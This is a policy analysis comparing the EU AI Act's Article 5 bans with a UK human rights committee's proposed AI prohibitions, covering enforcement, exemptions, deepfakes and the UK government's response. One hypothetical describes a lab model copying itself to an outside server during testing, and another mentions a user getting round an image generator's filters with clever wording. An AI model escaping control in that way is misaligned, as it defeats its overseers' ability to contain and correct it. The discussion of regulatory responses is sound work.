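| (a) Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Subliminal techniques | Wider on subliminal techniques, because it has no harm condition; narrower on manipulation and deception, which it omits |
| (b) Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | None, unless the system profiles people | Silent |
| (ba) Realistic intimate images of a real person without consent | None | Silent |
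| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | None | Silent |
| (c) Social scoring | Inappropriate profiling | Undefined |
| (d) Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | Inappropriate profiling | Undefined |
| (e) Untargeted scraping of faces | Inappropriate use of biometric data | Undefined |
| (f) Emotion inference at work or in education | Emotional inference | Wider, because it covers every setting |
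| (g) Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Inappropriate use of biometric data | Undefined |
| (h) Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public | Inappropriate use of biometric data | Undefined |
| No equivalent | Very powerful systems that risk serious harm | Wider |

The EU's entries describe a practice and limit the ban to a particular setting, purpose or degree of harm, often with exceptions. The committee named broad subjects and left the limits to a consultation. A company could usually tell from Article 5 whether its product was banned, but half of the committee's list is too broad for that.

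The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because the EU spent more than two and a half years negotiating its list. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2* identifies only three types of ban in the European Commission's first draft, from 2021: manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, and biometric identification by the police. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes how the final Act came to include more bans than the Commission had proposed. The committee's list may also change in consultation. For example, if ministers limited the ban on emotional inference to workplaces, many of the remaining uses would presumably need prior approval instead.

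### Start date and enforcement so far

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, but for the first 18 months regulators could do little about a breach. The rules on enforcing it started only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), and in May 2026 member states were still choosing their enforcement authorities. But the bans have direct effect, so people affected by a forbidden practice could already ask a national court to stop it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025).

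Hungary exposed the weakness of this arrangement within weeks, when its parliament let the police use facial recognition in March 2025 to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the EU's rule on live identification, which allows the police to look for suspects only if the offence is serious. The dispute was partly about whether Hungary's system, which compared still pictures with official photographs, worked quickly enough to count as "real-time".

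There appears to be no published fine under Article 5 so far. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) describes incidents at AI laboratories as the Act's first enforcement test. If so, regulators had not enforced the bans before then.

The absence of cases doesn't mean that the practices are rare. Commission staff reviewed 3,791 AI incidents recorded in an international database between January 2024 and May 2025. Roughly a fifth either fell within Article 5 or were close enough to need checking. Most entries came from news reports around the world, so the figure is a poor measure of how common the practices are in the EU, but it suggests that regulators will have something to investigate.

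The committee wants the bans and a new regulator in the same bill, and the wording Rijo quotes has no start date. Parliament could avoid the EU's 18-month gap by setting up the regulator first.

### Who is exempt

Article 5 binds anyone who supplies a forbidden system in the EU or uses one there, with some exceptions. The Act exempts:

- systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes
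- systems that their makers developed and put into service solely for scientific research
- research and development before a system reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions
- people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

The national security exemption covers only AI systems used exclusively for that purpose, so if an intelligence agency lent its facial recognition software to the ordinary police, the police would have to follow Article 5. Free and open-source software is exempt from much of the Act, but not from the bans in Article 5.

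None of these exemptions appears in the committee's wording as Rijo quotes it. The committee may want to bind the intelligence agencies, which would make its bans far stricter than the EU's, or it may have left exemptions to the consultation along with everything else. The second is more likely, because the committee wants the AI Bill to give effect to the Framework Convention, which makes allowances for national security and excludes defence.

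The two approaches conflict on research. The EU bans the supply or use of certain systems but generally lets laboratories build them. The committee would ban the "development" of very powerful systems, so a research exemption like the EU's would defeat the purpose of that ban. Such an exemption would suit the ban on emotional inference, but Parliament would need to word it carefully. The EU's version may not cover an academic who analyses videos with an ordinary commercial model, because that model was not built solely for research.

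### When Article 5 binds a British company

The Act can still apply to British companies after Brexit. It covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It also covers organisations that use AI from a base in the EU, and suppliers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

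For example, a company in Leeds that makes software to score job applicants' emotions in video interviews can't sell it to an employer in Madrid. It also can't analyse the employer's interviews in Leeds and email back the scores, because the employer would be using the output in Spain. If the company has an office in Dublin, it can't use the software on applicants there.

Article 5 doesn't stop a British company from selling a product banned in the EU to an employer in Manchester, or from using it on its own applicants in Leeds, though UK data protection and equality law would apply. The practical case for a UK ban on practices the EU already forbids is that it would protect people in Britain from products that British companies can't sell in the EU. A company that already complies with the EU's ban would also find a matching UK ban cheap to follow. The cost rises wherever the committee's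 wording is wider, since the company would have to withdraw products that are now lawful in both markets, such as software that detects anger in customers' voices.

### Fines and regulators

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €140 million. For small and medium-sized businesses the limit is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €280,000. Each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies, which matters because several of the bans mainly concern the police and other authorities.

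National authorities enforce most of the Act. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, and the AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees some systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, expanded the AI Office's role in July 2026. The office now covers most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a leading laboratory's own chatbot, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises in the EU and order companies to explain their systems. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can add a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

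The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for "strong sanctions" in its summary but gave no figure there. Rijo reports that the committee wants an independent regulator able to take systems off the market. That power may matter more than the size of a fine, because a rich company can pay a fine and carry on, but it can't earn money from a product it is banned from selling. A single regulator would also be simpler than the EU's mixture of national and central authorities. It would need enough staff, though, as do the authorities in the EU. The Commission has said that enforcement there will depend on member states giving their authorities adequate resources.

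### Sexualised deepfakes in EU law

The committee's summary describes sexualised deepfakes as a human rights problem, but none of its proposed bans clearly covers them. The closest is the ban on "inappropriate use of biometric data". But an app that turns a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude picture does not need to identify her, so the photograph may not count as biometric data under UK law.

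The EU had the same gap. In its 2026 review of Article 5, the European Commission concluded that the bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities did not apply to these tools, because the tools don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. The gap had become urgent by then, because in January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, were creating sexualised images of real women and children. The Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two UK regulators, the ICO and Ofcom, opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

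When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act, it did not include a ban on these tools. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, where national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament each added a version of the ban during the negotiations. The final law dates from 8 July 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

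Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing. Both bans apply differently to suppliers and users.

A company may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not supply a general system whose design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical changes, unless the company has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Those measures could include training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A user breaks the ban only by setting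 out to make the material, so someone who gets an explicit picture by accident does not break it.

The second rule for suppliers makes a product's legality depend on its safeguards, which is normal for regulation but unusual for a ban. The EU had little choice, because nearly every image generator could produce this material if its maker took no precautions, and an unconditional rule would have banned them all. The EU also stated in the law's recitals that companies may keep developing the technical ability to generate images.

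The definition of an intimate image is precise and fairly narrow. It excludes cartoons, as well as realistic pictures of a partly dressed person whose intimate parts are covered. This article would therefore not prohibit a tool that made a realistic picture of a colleague in underwear, even though she might find it almost as humiliating as a nude one.

### Sexualised deepfakes in UK law

UK law focuses on the person who makes or shares the image. In England and Wales, the current offence of sharing an intimate image without consent, under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, has been in force since January 2024 and covers images that only appear to show the victim. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating such an image of an adult and of asking someone else to create it, which have been in force since February 2026. These offences count a person in underwear as being in an intimate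 state, so they cover some pictures that the EU's ban does not.

Images of children come under an older and harsher law, the Protection of Children Act 1978, which makes it a crime to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Act applies whether the offender used AI, ordinary editing software or scissors and glue, provided the result looks like a photograph.

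Supplying the tools is a newer concern. In early 2026 Parliament was considering the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Narayan described this liability for developers to the committee. Ministers had also promised to use the bill against "nudification" tools, which make nude images of adults. Ofcom can separately act against online services that fail to protect users in the UK from illegal content.

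### A ban or a criminal offence

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo to a nudification app, receives a realistic nude picture of her, and never shows it to anyone. In England he has committed an offence, because he intentionally created the picture without her consent. But his colleague and the police will probably never find out.

The EU's ban tackles the problem earlier. If the app's maker offers it in the EU, the regulator can act against the maker without identifying Greg or any other user. Removing one app might prevent thousands of pictures, whereas convicting Greg deals with one. But because the Act exempts personal use, Greg would probably not have broken Article 5 if he lived in Lisbon. The EU relies on national criminal law for people like him, and a 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise sharing such material.

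If Greg instead used a mainstream image generator and got round its filters with clever wording, the company would comply with the EU's ban as long as its safeguards were reasonable and it dealt with the loophole once it knew about it. If the company had no filters, it would be in breach. An offence that covers only tools designed for this purpose would not apply to the company in either case, so a ban that takes account of safeguards has an advantage when ordinary products cause the harm.

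The advantages of a criminal offence are that it can lead to prison, expresses society's judgement of what the offender did, and does not depend on whether the software counts as AI. But it also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and an identifiable offender. It therefore suits deepfakes, where somebody chose to wrong a particular victim, much better than emotion inference at work. If a large employer buys the software, a manager sets it up and a supplier maintains it, there may be no individual who acted with criminal intent, even though staff are harmed.

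The Commission's method for reviewing Article 5 would help Parliament choose between the two. Before the Commission recommends a new ban, it asks whether the practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and whether other EU law leaves a gap. If Parliament asked the second question about UK law, it would find little reason to add another ban on making sexual deepfakes, which is already illegal, but good reason to restrict the companies that supply general image generators without safeguards. The committee's test, incompatibility with human rights, does not include that question. Asking it would also help with subliminal techniques, which UK law already forbids in broadcasting.

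### Criticism that the exceptions are too wide

Campaigners have complained about gaps in Article 5 since the EU began drafting it. ALLAI objected that the original ban on manipulation covered only "a very rare and narrow set of practices". In 2022 Access Now's *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act* welcomed a proposed ban on predicting individuals' crimes, but found it troubling that the draft didn't also ban crime predictions about places and groups, or emotion recognition. The EU later added a limited ban on emotion inference, but Article 5 still generally doesn't ban predictions of where crime will happen.

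The Commission received 547 responses to a 2025 consultation, and slightly more than 10% of respondents asked for additional bans. Several wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration, where a border officer might use it to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying. The Commission flagged the issue for further consideration but saw no immediate need for a ban, because it had no evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people's rights.

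That answer is weak, because those rules were not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this type of system. Until then, emotion recognition at a border will be neither forbidden nor subject to the high-risk duties the Commission relies on, although data protection law and a duty to inform people still apply. Evidence of how well the high-risk duties work can't be gathered until they take effect.

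UK drafters could learn from this to start both parts of the system together. If the approval rules aren't yet working when the consultation moves a use of AI from the banned list to the group that needs prior approval, that use would be unregulated.

### Criticism that the terms are too vague

Companies complain instead that lawyers can argue over the words that limit a ban. Article 5(1)(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, applies only if a system distorts behaviour "materially" and impairs a decision "appreciably", in a way that is "reasonably likely" to cause "significant" harm. Governments shared the concern when they negotiated the deepfake ban. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2026), Ireland supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

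Guidance can make vague terms easier to apply, but the EU has twice been late with it. The Commission issued its guidelines on the original bans two days after they took effect. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, points out on its website that those guidelines do not cover the new bans. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the new bans until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies will have to comply for at least five weeks before the final version is available, and they face fines of up to 7% of turnover if they misjudge what is banned.

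The UK could fairly easily do better by publishing the guidance first and starting the bans several months later. The committee's plan to consult on the list would help if ministers consulted on draft wording and worked examples as well as the general subjects.

The two criticisms conflict, because an exception usually introduces another term that someone has to interpret, while a ban without exceptions is clearer but covers harmless products. The committee's phrase "emotional inference" has the second problem, and the deepfake ban suggests a way to reduce it. Parliament could forbid companies to supply software intended to score workers' emotions, and require the makers of general chatbots to take reasonable steps to stop employers from using them for that purpose. The university chatbot that offers a distressed student a crisis line would then be lawful. A regulator would still have to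 decide which steps were reasonable, but only for general products, and the maker of a dedicated scoring tool could not avoid the ban by adding safeguards.

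## The government's response and the route to legislation

Parliament needs a bill before it can settle the wording of a ban. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced an AI Bill.

### The promised AI Bill

Rijo reports that in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. This was a weak promise, and the list of bills accompanying the speech did not include one on AI.

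The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they now wanted a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session. That October, a witness told the human rights committee there were rumours that even the consultation would not start until the new year, according to a UK Parliament transcript. When the next session began in 2026, there was still no bill.

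Meanwhile, the government maintained that existing human rights law was sufficient. In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, wrote that the UK already complied with its human rights obligations through laws including the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026).

The promised bill was always much narrower than the one the human rights committee wants. It concerned the developers of the most powerful models, so only one of the committee's proposed bans, the one on very powerful systems, clearly falls within its subject. Even if ministers had delivered the bill on time, it probably would not have addressed employers' scoring of workers' emotions.

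### Ministers' statements in September and October

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, inherited the manifesto promise when he took over as Labour leader. Nine days after the human rights committee published its report, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter did not commit the government to any of them.

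Narayan said more bluntly at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

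Copyright law and a shortage of data centres are poor substitutes for a ban. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position in English law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, and a developer can avoid the problem by buying licences or using its own material. Copyright law also doesn't address safety, so a company that had licensed all its training data could still lawfully build a model it couldn't control. A shortage of data centres is a practical limit rather than a legal one, and more investment could end it.

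On 12 October the minister sounded readier to act, saying in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). He added that the government would not rely on law alone. He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the government appointed inspectors in 1833. The comparison supports the human rights committee, which wants bans, at least as well as it supports the minister, because the Act that created the inspectors also gave them an absolute rule to enforce: most textile mills could not employ children under nine.

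### The missed deadline and the joint letter

Ministers missed the 14 November deadline for responding to the human rights committee. On 17 November the leaders of ten organisations, including Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE, Privacy International and Public Law Project, wrote to Burnham to complain. In the letter, which Open Rights Group posted on its website, they worried that the silence reflected an approach that "systematically overlooks" human rights.

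The signatories asked for an AI Bill that would, at minimum, ban AI technologies that are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights", but they did not list any. "Technologies" is broader than the committee's word, "uses". The difference could matter because facial recognition can both pick a face out of a crowd and unlock a phone, and the signatories probably did not mean to ban both.

The signatories also opposed any exemption that would reduce the ability to protect rights. This could still allow an exemption for a lorry driver's fatigue alarm, provided the employer couldn't use the footage for anything else, but not a blanket exemption for the police or intelligence agencies. They also want the UK to ratify the Framework Convention, which is compatible with that position because the treaty's national security exemption is optional.

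The government published its response on 20 November, six days late, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Open Rights Group posted the joint letter on 1 December without changing its complaint that the response was missing, which could mislead a reader who overlooked the letter's date. In the response, ministers emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. Business Quarter does not mention any answer on the bans, but the emphasis suggests that the government still largely held the position Narayan argued for in February.

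Burnham was clearer about timing on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs. Asked about an AI Bill, he indicated that agreement on international principles should come first. He hopes to secure that agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. Business Quarter reports that there is no timetable for a bill.

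Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. Together, these statements make a government bill before 2028 look unlikely, unless an incident or a rebellion by Labour MPs changes ministers' minds.

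### The business committee's alternative

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, had meanwhile proposed a different kind of law. Its report of 18 November focused on frontier models and identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. Officials have no statutory right to inspect a model, no system for independently checking companies' safety claims and no power to restrict or halt a release. Voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee that anyone will act if the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

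A power to stop a model differs from a ban because it depends on evidence about one system. If a laboratory's new model copied itself to an outside server during a test, a regulator with this power could order the laboratory to shut the model down. The human rights committee's ban would have made the project illegal from the start if it carried a serious enough risk of escape, but someone would have had to recognise that risk in advance.

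The business committee also found too few controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models. More controls at those stages would help where the human rights committee's prior approval system might come too late.

The business committee's summary and chapter headings do not propose banning any particular use of AI. The closest proposals are to criminalise the misuse of models for harm and to create a "digital rights framework" of protections and remedies. The chapter on digital rights is no more than two pages long, about the same length as the human rights committee's discussion of prohibitions. Unlike a ban, which could keep voice-scoring software out of a call centre, rights and remedies could help a worker there only once she knew that the software was scoring her voice.

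The MPs also want the government to define which harms and risks are acceptable. This could indirectly ban a type of AI system if ministers set a limit that no current system of that type could meet. By convention, the government should reply to their report by mid-January 2027.

### From recommendation to ban

If ministers accepted the human rights committee's proposal, they would first consult the public on what to prohibit. They would then have to draft a bill and find time for it in the Commons. Both Houses would debate it and could add or remove bans. The minister in charge would have to state whether the bill was compatible with Convention rights, and the human rights committee could examine that statement.

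A new law can take years to become enforceable, as the Online Safety Act 2023 did. The government published its plans in April 2019, Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, and platforms' first duties on illegal content became enforceable in March 2025, after Ofcom had written the codes of practice. Several criminal offences that Parliament had fully defined in the Act, including sharing intimate images without consent, took effect earlier, in January 2024.

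This is a good reason to define the bans in the Act itself. If a ban on scoring workers' emotions relied on a code to define "emotion", it could not take effect until the code existed. A code could still help with borderline cases, such as whether a headset that measures stress counts as safety equipment. It could work like the Highway Code, where breaking a rule is not automatically an offence but a court can take the breach into account.

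The bans would also need someone to enforce them. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the committee's plan for a single independent body that would receive concerns about AI, monitor harms, set codes and impose sanctions. Setting up this body could take a year or more. In the meantime, Parliament could let the ICO, which already investigates emotional inference and the use of biometric data, enforce the bans on both.

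### What could change without an AI Act

Some of what the committee wants needs no new Act. The ICO can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, as it did with Serco Leisure, and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It could also announce that it will treat emotion inference at work as unlawful unless the employer proves otherwise. This would deter many employers, but a court could disagree with the ICO's position, and the ICO could not stop a developer from selling software that processes no personal data until a customer switches it on.

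Ministers could solve part of the problem with automated decisions by making regulations. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets them specify, with the approval of both Houses, what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could say that approving hundreds of low scores without reading the files does not count. Ministers can also tell their own departments to stop using a system, though a later minister could reverse that decision just as easily.

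Amending a bill already before Parliament is quicker than starting a new one. In October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Burnham accepts that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. An amendment must also fit the subject of the bill, so MPs could hardly use a cyber security bill to ban emotion scoring in job interviews. The planned Police Reform Bill would better suit limits on facial recognition and on predicting who will commit crimes.

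The government has already banned some uses in this piecemeal way. In his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. This method works for harms that have caused public outrage, but it is less likely to help with harms that few people notice, such as a hidden score in a personnel file.

Backbenchers can also introduce bills, as Alex Sobel did on superintelligence. But the Commons normally gives private members' bills priority on only 13 Fridays in a session, and a few opponents can keep talking until the time runs out. Lord Holmes of Richmond's bill to create an AI regulator passed the House of Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Private members' bills are therefore more useful for putting pressure on ministers than for making law without their support.

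### Growth and access to the best models

The economic case against legislation starts from the large gains AI could bring. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. The low end would be worth about £12 billion. These figures cover all AI. A ban on scoring workers' moods would put very little of that output at risk, but a ban that stopped people from using general-purpose models could cost much more.

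Reynolds's main worry was that Britain might pass a law and then lose access to frontier models. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Companies do sometimes withhold products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. But Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law rather than the AI Act, and that it still planned to launch in the UK, where data protection rules were nearly identical. So uncertainty about how regulators would apply the law seems to have mattered more than the law's text, which is an argument for making bans precise rather than for avoiding them.

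Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The government's clause on inspecting foreign companies is based on much the same view, so it is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law. A discretionary power to test a model is less demanding than a requirement to submit every model for testing, but a company that objected to British inspectors could withdraw from the British market in response to either.

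His argument is also much weaker for most of the bans the human rights committee wants. An American AI lab has little reason to withhold its best model from Britain over a ban on social scoring or on police predictions about individuals. The proposed ban on emotional inference is the exception, because the committee's wording, taken literally, could make general chatbots illegal and drive their makers out of the UK market.

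The Joint Committee on Human Rights said the government had concentrated on the growth benefits of AI. On regulatory burden, its chair said the rules should be aimed at the greatest risks. Ministers have argued that regulation can help growth. In their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a 2025 strategy for spreading the technology, they wrote that the right rules "will drive AI trust and adoption across the economy". The consultancy Handley Gill quoted this in written evidence to Parliament and pointed out that neither the plan nor the response mentioned human rights.

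A clear ban may cost small firms less than a system of conditions. Under conditions, a recruitment agency that wanted to buy emotion-scoring software would have to assess it, explain it to applicants and monitor the results. If the law banned the sale of the software, the agency would not have to do this work.
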